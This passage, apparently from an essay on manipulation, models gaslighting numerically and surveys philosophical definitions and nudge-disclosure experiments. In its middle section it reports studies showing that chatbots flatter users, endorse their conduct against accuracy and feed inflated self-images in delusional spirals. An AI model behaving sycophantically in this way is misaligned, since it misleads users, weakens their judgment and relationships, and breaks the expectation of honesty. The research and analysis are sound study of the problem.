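A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the process could sustain itself. Suppose Paula rates the reliability of her own judgment from 0 to 100. Her own evidence, such as how often her memory has turned out to be right, suggests 70. Gregory seems to think it is 30. The less she trusts herself, the more she relies on him, so she gives his opinion a weight of 1 minus her self-assessment divided by 100. She starts at 70, which gives his opinion a weight of 0.3 and her own evidence a weight of 0.7:

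0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58

She now trusts herself less, so his opinion gets a weight of 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.58 × 70 + 0.42 × 30 = 53.2. If she keeps repeating it, she settles at 50, where his opinion and her evidence count equally. If his weight had stayed at 0.3, she would have stopped at 58. The further drop of eight points comes from the loop alone, without Gregory offering anything new.

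This assumes that Paula always returns to her original evidence. If she forgets it or no longer believes it, she may instead start each time from her latest self-assessment. The table compares the two cases.

| Step | Paula returns to her own evidence | Paula starts from her last self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 46.2 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 32.8 |
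| Eventually | 50 | 30 |

In the second case, Paula ends up fully accepting Gregory's opinion of her. That may be one reason gaslighters attack memory in particular. As long as Paula can remember the times she was right, or has them written down, she will move only part of the way toward his opinion.

The loop is hard for the person in it to spot because each step seems sensible. Deferring to other people about yourself is often right. Someone with a concussion should believe their family about what happened that morning, and anyone who learns that their memory is poor should rely on it less. Paula's mistake is that her trust in Gregory depends only on how much she doubts herself, not on whether he is honest or well informed. To find that out, she would have to rely on her own judgment, which she has come to distrust.

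Flattery, by contrast, limits its own effect in this calculation. If Paula's evidence suggests 50 and a flatterer seems to think 90, she first rates herself 70. That added confidence makes her trust herself more and the flatterer less, so her rating drops back and settles at about 64. This limit would be weaker if praise also made her trust the flatterer more.

### Flattery from chatbots

AI systems often agree with their users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users said they had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online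 forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such approval affects people. In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more "in the right". They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

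The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants rated themselves as more in the right after an approving reply, by 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

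These comparisons combine the effects of approval and disapproval. If one chatbot tells people they were right and another tells them they were wrong, some of the difference between the two groups may come from people who changed their minds after criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They made the neutral chatbot's replies by generating ordinary ones and then removing any approving language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side.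 Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that disapproval accounted for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Self-ratings and certainty

Being told you were right in a quarrel might also raise your opinion of yourself in general. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots. Some chatbots validated participants' opinions on political issues such as gun control and others challenged them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

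Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks, often involving something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves slightly more favourably than those with the neutral one did, by 0.06 SD when comparing themselves with the average person and by 0.11 SD when comparing themselves with people they knew. Both differences could have been due to chance.

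The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this, including when they measured self-ratings. Rathje and colleagues measured them after a brief political conversation, when any boost would have been fresh, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured them at the end of the three weeks. So flattery from a chatbot may raise self-ratings briefly, but there is little evidence so far that the effect builds up.

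The findings on certainty are also mixed. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' gun-control experiment raised people's certainty in their opinions by about four percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more certain after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the challenging one, but no more certain than after talking to the neutral one.

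When a chatbot makes people more certain, the cause may be the facts it selects rather than its praise. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested validation and facts separately. One-sided facts made opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This looks like selection neglect, in which people don't account for how the evidence was chosen, in this case by the chatbot.

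*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to give examples that fitted the user's guess. Such examples can make someone more certain without bringing them closer to the right rule. Random examples of the true rule helped people more, because some contradicted what they expected.

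A sycophantic chatbot can still offer facts that weaken the user's opinion. According to a summary reproduced on the website Human Progress, an experiment gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. The AI flattered them and offered more considerations for their initial leanings than against them, but on average they moved away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people had already thought of the points in their favour, while the few on the other side were new to them.

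### Why people don't discount the praise

According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), praise loses its effect when people see it as manipulative, but users rarely suspect an AI system of having a motive for praising them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". Those in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

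Flattery also seems to increase trust, which would weaken the limit in Paula's calculation. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people trusted the approving chatbot more than the disapproving one and were 13% more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, which is a belief about how they appear to someone else. They did not claim that its advice was more useful.

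In the three-week study, people who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others. Most of them probably did not notice so small a change, and those who did may have blamed their friends.

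A few chatbot users have formed wildly inflated ideas of themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from such cases. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by describing an idea as the kind that becomes worth billions. In 3.6%, they claimed that other people admired the user or would in the future. These claims give users a false reflected appraisal by telling them what people they have never met think of them. The percentages come from extreme cases, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots do this in ordinary use.

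## Tests based on concealment and on bypassing reason

Anchors, repeated slogans and flattery from a chatbot can all change people's beliefs without their noticing. One natural way to define manipulation is therefore by what the target misses. In some versions of this definition, the influence bypasses the target's reasoning. In others, the target reasons but doesn't know about the influence or the aim behind it.

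Philosophers usually test such definitions against examples. A good definition should include tactics that nearly everyone calls manipulative, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, and exclude those that few people object to, such as printing a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet or wearing a suit to a job interview.

### Influence without deliberation

On the strictest version, manipulation changes what people do without any input from their deliberation. Subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning would qualify if they worked as people imagine. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) takes a purer case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants Beth, an academic in his department, to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her into wanting to.

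Almost no ordinary tactic meets this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's ten ways of influencing Tonya completely bypasses her deliberation. If he exaggerates the advantages of X or makes her feel guilty about Y, she still weighs X against Y. A patient who hears only the survival rate also thinks about whether to have the operation. The strict test does allow the cigarette packet and the suit, but only because it allows nearly every real form of influence.

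### Hidden influence

A looser version requires only that the target be unaware of the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that people are manipulated when they don't know or don't understand how someone is affecting their choices. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended the best-known version in 2019, in work on online manipulation. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Under the second condition, an influence doesn't count as hidden merely because the target wasn't paying attention.

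This view is appealing because it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both leave people knowing why they acted. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint, for example, can explain why he did it. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't evaluate or resist it. The definition also covers framing, anchoring, misdirection and gaslighting, which otherwise have little in common.

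The concealment test has some surprising results, though. Suppose you plan to spend the evening drinking, although you think you shouldn't. Your friends secretly agree to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay at home, glad of your decision. By this test, your friends manipulated you. If they had instead waved your favourite cocktail under your nose until you gave in, they would not have manipulated you, because you could see what they were doing. Many people would probably judge these two cases the other way round.

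Open tactics are the biggest problem for the claim that manipulation is hidden by definition. Nagging is hard to miss, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe in *Online manipulation* that people can recognise a guilt trip, feel guilty anyway and act on the guilt. People also complain about obviously manipulative advertising, such as camping gear advertisements that appear after someone watches an outdoor documentary. That complaint would make no sense if manipulation had to be hidden.

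Jongepier and Klenk consider several replies. One is that seemingly open manipulation is really coercion. This is hard to believe of a teenager who nags for a phone, since the parent can refuse. Another is that the manipulator need only intend the influence to be hidden. This may explain the case of clumsy advertisers, but the teenager wants to be noticed.

A more promising reply is that people may know in general that Facebook tries to keep them scrolling, yet not be aware of it while they scroll. This resembles the bias blind spot. But the reply doesn't explain the case of the parent, who is aware of the nagging throughout.

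Anyone who holds this view must also specify what has to be hidden. An interviewer sees the candidate's suit and knows why he wore it, but may not realise how much it improved her opinion of him. If an unnoticed effect is enough, dressing well counts as manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a similar problem by asking whether a government that requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes the pictures work.

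Defenders can answer that people need only be able to rely on their ordinary assumptions. A smoker assumes that the health authorities put the picture there to discourage smoking by frightening or disgusting her, and she is right. But suppose the drinks industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would turn to alcohol. Her assumptions would then be wrong, and she could fairly feel manipulated. The picture and its effect on her would be the same in both cases, so the hidden purpose makes the difference here.

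### Hidden purposes

Some philosophers therefore focus on the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad wrote in 2019 that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. In 2020, Gregory Whitfield proposed that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. Iago fits both descriptions, since he poses as Othello's friend. People who are wrong about the purpose of an influence have less reason to examine it carefully. Exaggeration, for example, probably works best on someone who thinks she is getting neutral advice.

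This version counts the surgeon who always quotes the survival rate as manipulative, since his patients don't know why he does it. It does not count the cigarette packet or the interview suit as manipulation, because their purposes are obvious.

But the purpose of nagging is just as obvious. Teenagers who press a friend to smoke don't hide what they want, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what would make it stop. Whitfield's emphasis on deniability helps with some of these cases, since a person who guilt-trips someone can always claim to be merely sharing their feelings. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, nagging and peer pressure don't seem to depend on deniability.

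### Non-rational influence

Manipulation may not depend on whether the target notices it. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On a broad reading, this covers any influence that works by non-rational means. A guilt trip then counts as manipulation even if the target recognizes it, because it works through guilt and not through the merits of the choice.

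Nagging is a less clear case. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone to get some peace has an intelligible reason, and the teenager has arguably changed the parent's options by making refusal more unpleasant. On Raz's wording, that looks more like mild coercion than manipulation.

The larger problem is that the broad reading classes too many things as manipulation. A picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing she didn't already know. One day in a suit is poor evidence of what a candidate is normally like. Even the Golden Rule often works by getting people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and few would call that manipulative.

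One response is to call all of these manipulation but say that only some manipulation is wrong, in which case we would need another test to pick out the wrong kind. Another is to count appropriate emotions as part of reasoning. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that produces it might help a smoker think. This seems right to medical campaigners and philosophers who reject a sharp split between reason and emotion, but it requires a way to tell which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is close to what the test was supposed to determine.

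### Sunstein's criterion

Sunstein argues that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation need not be hidden. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it gives shoppers something to think about. A child's nagging for a phone would be manipulative if it wore a parent down until they stopped thinking about whether to buy it, but probably not if the parent considered the matter carefully and gave in.

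Sunstein's definition depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. He accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnap victim. Critics reply that if it is justified, the rescuers engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they needed to, so his definition implies that they did not manipulate the kidnapper. Sunstein could avoid this by defining "sufficiently" as enough for a person to make up their own mind, whether or not anyone owes them that. The rescuers would then be manipulating the kidnapper with good reason, like the FBI interrogator who guilt-trips a terrorist into revealing a bomb.

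The table shows how each test classifies the standard examples.

| Test | Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure | Smoking pictures and interview suits |
|---|---|---|
| Common judgment | Manipulation | Acceptable |
| No input from deliberation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Pictures are not; suits are unclear |
| Hidden purpose | Mostly not manipulation | Not manipulation |
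| Non-rational influence | Mostly manipulation | Manipulation |
| Too little reflection | Depends on what is sufficient | Depends on what is sufficient |

In a 2025 book, Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and applies it to areas including artificial intelligence, deepfakes, social pressure and "sludge" (deliberately making something harder to do than necessary). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the law if it identifies the forms governments should regulate.

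This is a reasonable answer to many of the counterexamples, since no court needs to rule on a teenager's nagging. But a company has to know in advance which designs are illegal, and it can't learn that from the word "sufficiently". Lawmakers would have to name particular practices or set a standard of their own.

### Manipulating people through their reasoning

In another kind of counterexample, the targets reason well. Gorin imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical about God and the truth of Scripture, but he regularly quotes Scripture when arguing for his policies. He wants these voters to infer that he is like them and therefore deserves their support. He relies on their reasoning rather than bypassing it, because the plan would fail if they couldn't draw the inference.

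The obvious reply is that Jones subverts their reasoning even if he doesn't bypass it. Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert" and offers a counterexample to each. It could mean putting people into a state in which they can't think properly, as politicians do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a manipulator can also use a weakness that is already there. In one of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor has privately decided not to give her. Without impairing her ability to think, he manipulates her into "refusing" it by telling her that 10% of patients don't survive it, knowing that she would still want it if he said that 90% do.

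Suppose, then, that subverting someone's reasoning means preventing it from serving its function, which is to help them act on their own beliefs and values. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and not worth continuing. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and takes his own life. James exploited no bias, and Jacques acted consistently with his beliefs.

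Someone could still object that those beliefs were mistaken and that James took advantage of the mistake. So Gorin describes a case with no mistake. A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You believed true things for good reasons, yet if you later read his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

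Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. The last case is debatable, because the man was arguably only preparing to manipulate you and had not yet done so. But if Gorin is right, a test based only on the target's reasoning cannot identify every case of manipulation.

The hidden-purpose test does better here, since you would not have trusted the man if you had known his plan. It fits Jones less neatly, because the voters know he wants their votes. He hides from them that he doesn't share their beliefs.

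### Would it still work if announced?

Concealment suggests a practical test, which is to announce the influence and see whether it still works. Iago could not have told Othello his purpose and still succeeded. In 2011, a committee of the British House of Lords recommended that how covert a nudge is should be one of the main criteria for judging it. The committee thought telling people directly was ethically best, but accepted that a nudge could be open enough if a perceptive person could spot it, partly because fuller disclosure might make it less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens had earlier written that such techniques "typically work best in the dark".

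Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) using defaults, options that take effect unless people choose something else. More than 750 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms the ticked answers favoured prolonging life, and on others they favoured comfort by declining the treatment.

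Some participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the share of participants who chose comfort, averaged across the five treatments.

| Situation | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, default not announced | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
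| First form, default announced beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, default announced after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The announced default still influenced people's choices, which Loewenstein and colleagues took as evidence that nudges may not depend on deceit. But its effect was more than two-fifths smaller than that of the unannounced default, and of the five treatments only dialysis showed a clear effect on its own. With groups of this size, the drop could be due to chance. It is also what we would expect if Bovens was right that nudges work best in the dark, since his view allows them to work less well when people know about them.

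Strong preferences mattered more than disclosure. When the form asked about overall goals, more than 75% of participants chose comfort, whichever answer was ticked in advance. The participants were highly educated and were making hypothetical decisions, so people filling in real forms might respond differently.

*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with real money. The researchers gave each of 498 students €10 and invited them to give some of it to a fund that buys carbon emission permits and takes them out of use. One group typed an amount into an empty box. The others saw a button for giving the default amount of €8 and had to click through to another screen to give a different amount. Some of these students also read that the default might influence their decision, some that its purpose was to encourage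 higher contributions, and some both.

The default raised contributions, and none of the messages significantly changed its effect. Bruns and colleagues also found no evidence for their expectation that a warning would put off people who dislike being told what to do.

Most later studies had similar results. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and found that disclosure almost never made nudges less effective. In one exception, by Gråd and colleagues, disclosure reduced the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Disclosure sometimes even makes nudges more effective. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that people went along with online defaults more often when those who set them volunteered an explanation.

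One of the two main weaknesses of this evidence is that many participants don't take in the disclosure. In several of the studies that Michaelsen reviewed, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, telling people that an option was preselected raised the share who noticed from about a third to nearly 60%. These experiments therefore show the effect of announcing a nudge, which is not quite the same as the effect of people knowing about it.

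The announcement can also act as a second nudge, because participants may read it as a request. The researcher usually sets the default and often benefits from it, for instance when the default is to answer extra questions without pay. In one study, the announcement on its own had a somewhat larger effect than the default. Michaelsen still thinks that if disclosure made people strongly resist nudges, the many experiments so far would have shown it.

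### Influences that survive disclosure

If a default keeps its full effect even when everyone understands it, people may have considered it and decided to follow it, perhaps because they take it as advice from someone who knows more than they do. There is little to object to in that case. But they may also be unable or unwilling to correct for its influence, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

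The advance-directive experiment shows why this matters. Participants who read the announcement knew that another group had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked answers as a recommendation, but the answers still swayed them. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, none of which is a good reason to accept or refuse a feeding tube: the default may have changed how people thought about the choice, people may not have bothered to reconsider, or they may have wanted to be consistent.

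Anchoring and repetition are even clearer cases, since both still influence people who have been warned about them. A persuader could truthfully announce the use of either and still succeed. The disclosure test is therefore most lenient towards the biases that people find hardest to correct. Nagging also passes the test, because it is already open.

Some harmless influences fail the concealment test. For example, a woman who praises a nervous friend's speech mainly to calm him down can hardly tell him so beforehand. The test shows whether an influence depends on the target's ignorance, but doesn't settle whether it is fair.

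Disclosure is still useful because people can act on it as well as try to correct their own judgment. A patient who knows that her surgeon always quotes the survival rate can ask for the death rate or see someone else. People also seem to care about when they find out. In some of the studies Michaelsen reviewed, participants thought worse of whoever had set a default if they learned about it only after choosing, but not if they were told in advance.

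## Tests based on bad reasons, indifference and pressure

A surgeon who admits that he always quotes the survival rate passes the disclosure test, but his patients may still misjudge their operations. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as leading people into a mistake, whether or not they notice the influence.

Claudia Mills proposed in 1995 that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, and care only whether those reasons work. Iago's hints about Othello's wife fit this description, but some manipulation involves no reasons at all. Anne Barnhill imagines such a case in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a draft of a chapter she published in 2014. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes buyers keener, though nobody takes the smell as an argument for buying the house.

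Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers the cookies too. He holds that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what we think we have most reason to do, and emotions should draw our attention to what matters. He defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle calls definitions of this type trickery accounts.

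This test can separate fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, which her father thinks is a waste of money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. In another, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her it was wrong, until she feels guilty and gives it back. He manipulates her only in the first case, because he thinks her guilt is excessive in that case but not in the second. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet also passes the test, because lung cancer is worth fearing.

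Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is still too broad. If an adviser persuades a president to invade a country by telling him that it will help him win re-election, she thinks the adviser has merely informed him, even though the adviser knows that this motive is far too selfish. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that typically goes against their own interests, or probably does in this case. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine still manipulates him, even though the medicine is good for him. Barnhill also has to exclude lying and intimidation by name, and admits that this may look ad hoc.

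### Pressure and weakness of will

Nagging and peer pressure don't always involve a false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle, who developed his Mistake Account in a 2025 book, answers that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will. Suppose a mother thinks that keeping her son off a phone matters more than avoiding an evening of whining, but she gives in because the whining is happening now. She has made a mistake by her own standards without believing anything false.

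If the whining really were worse than the phone, she would be right to give in, and on this account her son would not have manipulated her. So nagging would stop being manipulation once it became unbearable enough, which seems odd.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, makes a similar objection using an example from Barnhill. A couple are arguing about whether to take the family camping. The partner who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and the children cheer. The other partner gives in, correctly judging that a camping trip is better than disappointing the children. This looks like manipulation, even though nobody has made a mistake.

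Barnhill sets this case aside as manipulation of a situation, not of a person, and Noggle's 1996 paper draws a similar distinction. But the distinction is hard to maintain. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, he changes her options, so he would count as manipulating her situation. Yet emotional blackmail seems to affect someone's mind at least as directly as Iago's trick of leaving a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello.

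Cohen also describes a case of manipulation that involves neither pressure nor a mistake. Gabby would be equally happy with option A or option D, but Daphne badly wants her to choose D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, then to move from B to C, and then from C to D. Gabby reasons well at every step and ends up with an option she was happy with from the start, but she has followed a plan she knew nothing about. A defender of Noggle could say that Gabby mistakenly thought the advice had no plan behind it. But then Daphne's hidden purpose, rather than the reasons she gave, makes this manipulation.

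### Whose mistake?

Mistake accounts of manipulation need a standard for what counts as a mistake. Mills, and Noggle in his 1996 paper, used the influencer's own standard, but Jason Hanna argued in 2015 for an objective one. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent.

A sincere fanatic might recruit people to a cult with terrible arguments that he finds completely convincing. By his own standard, he is not manipulating them, because he is leading them to the truth. He is leading them into error by an objective standard, but if that were enough to make someone a manipulator, the doctors who once recommended bloodletting in good faith would have been manipulators too.

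Noggle's choice matches how we usually think about lying. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is wrong but not a liar. Likewise, a publicist who promotes a vaccine by citing trials he believes are fake is trying to mislead people, even if the trials turn out to be sound.

The fanatic can be sincere about his cause and still manipulate people, because he may believe the conclusion more firmly than any particular argument for it. If he invents a miracle to win over a doubter, he manipulates her by his own standard. A harder case is a preacher who terrifies a child with descriptions of hell because he thinks sinners ought to feel terror. Under the 1996 test, this isn't manipulation, though many people would think it should count.

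### Failing to track reasons

Other accounts ask whether an influence follows the reasons the target actually has. In 2018 Gorin defined manipulation as deliberate, non-coercive influence that meets at least one of four conditions. Suppose a pharmacist gets a customer to buy a vitamin. He manipulates her if:

- he thinks she doesn't have a good enough reason to buy it;
- he thinks she does, but her reason isn't what motivates him to sell it to her;
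- her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to buy it for a different one, for example to please him;
- he uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a framing effect.

The second condition explains how someone can manipulate you with sound advice, as in the example of the man who gave it so that you would believe a lie he planned to tell later. But the condition also seems to cover a pharmacist who recommends the right vitamin purely for the commission.

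Cohen argues that we need to know which ulterior motives matter, and that we can't learn this from the definition. For example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully says that she would meet useful people there, while privately hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. But if David had approached Dina with the same advice and the same hope, knowing that she was attracted to him, Cohen thinks this would have been manipulation.

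The fourth condition also covers harmless gestures, such as an encouraging pat on a colleague's shoulder. Hanna's definition avoids this by counting a non-rational influence as manipulation only if it makes the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, leading them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason rather than bypass it.

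The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these accounts also have to say which reasons they mean. Suppose Irving guilt-trips Tonya into revealing where she hid a bomb. If her reasons depend on her own aims, he has led her away from those reasons. If they include her moral duties, he has helped her see the most important reason, and the guilt trip may not be manipulation.

### Not caring whether the target sees the reasons

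In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk bases the test on how the influencer chooses a method rather than on the target's reasons. An honest persuader chooses a method because it helps the other person see their reasons, and would choose a different one if it didn't. A manipulator chooses whatever works, so they may use good arguments but would drop them if something else worked better.

Klenk calls this negligence, but a manipulator need not be careless in the ordinary sense. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) points out that Iago plans very carefully but doesn't care at all whether Othello has good reasons for his jealousy. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar tries to say something false.

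This account covers peer pressure without requiring that the target make a mistake. It also covers manipulation that isn't consciously planned. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Unlike Gorin's second condition, Klenk's test doesn't require good motives. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits can pass it without caring about the people who read the poster.

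Klenk's test is also more useful for judging the fanatic. He is a manipulator if he would turn to tricks as soon as his arguments stopped working, even while they still work. But if he would rather lose a recruit than win her without helping her see the reasons he thinks she has to join, he is mistaken, not manipulative.

But the test covers a lot of innocent behaviour. A father who gets his small daughter dressed by turning it into a race may care only about leaving the house on time. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and says that whether this is wrong depends on the context. As children grow up, parents owe them more explanation. The test is also hard to apply, because it depends on what someone would have done in other circumstances, which outsiders can seldom observe. The surgeon's record would help here. If he quotes the survival rate to every patient, including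 those who already underestimate the danger, he probably isn't choosing it to help them understand.

### Does the method favour the truth?

Another approach is to judge the method, which doesn't require knowing what anyone is thinking. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, under ideal conditions, it works better for the side that is right. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric, meaning they work as well for one side as for the other. A health agency can film a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who survived asbestos-related cancer because of research it paid for. If both hire good film-makers, the films will be about equally convincing.

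Suppose a method convinces 60% of people when a claim is true and 20% when it is false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely before the method convinced her should now put the odds at 60 to 20, or 75%. If the method convinces 60% of people either way, her being convinced is no evidence for the claim, and she should stay at 50%.

Repetition does badly on this test because it makes both true and false statements seem truer. A selection of true facts can also do badly. The customer could have seen the same four favourable studies whether or not the supplement worked.

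Alexander was writing about how to win political arguments, and his test doesn't work as a definition of manipulation. Clear handwriting helps true and false claims equally, and nobody objects to it. Methods that favour the truth can also serve the persuader at the listener's expense. For example, the prosecutor's investigation won him more convictions without making the judge any more accurate.

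Alexander also limits the claim to conditions in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. Between ordinary people, a practised debater can often defeat a clumsy one who is right. He thinks people should use symmetric methods when their opponents do, but that anyone who wins with these methods wins only by luck.

### Pressure short of coercion

Some philosophers base their account of manipulation on pressure instead of trying to explain the pressure as a mistake. They place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Typical cases include nagging, emotional blackmail, and a doctor letting a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor.

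Cohen argues that the amount of pressure doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion. For example, a gang member might threaten to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, while a rich man who enjoys toying with people might offer you a million dollars for them. The offer might be much harder to refuse, but only the threat is coercion.

Pressure is also absent from many standard cases of manipulation, such as listing an option first because people tend to choose whatever comes first. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this, and claim only that some manipulation works through pressure. Joel Rudinow, for example, concluded in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. A two-part definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both kinds. Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that manipulation is partly deception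 and partly coercion. It often is, but some cases involve only deception or only pressure, as when a conjuror misdirects an audience or teenagers press a friend to smoke without telling him anything untrue.

### A cluster with no sharp boundary

Perhaps no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that manipulation involves many features, such as deceptiveness, shrewdness and pressure, none of which is necessary or sufficient. In *Manipulation* (2025), another chapter of his book, Cohen develops this into ten criteria, including getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, hiding the influence, acting for one's own sake and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

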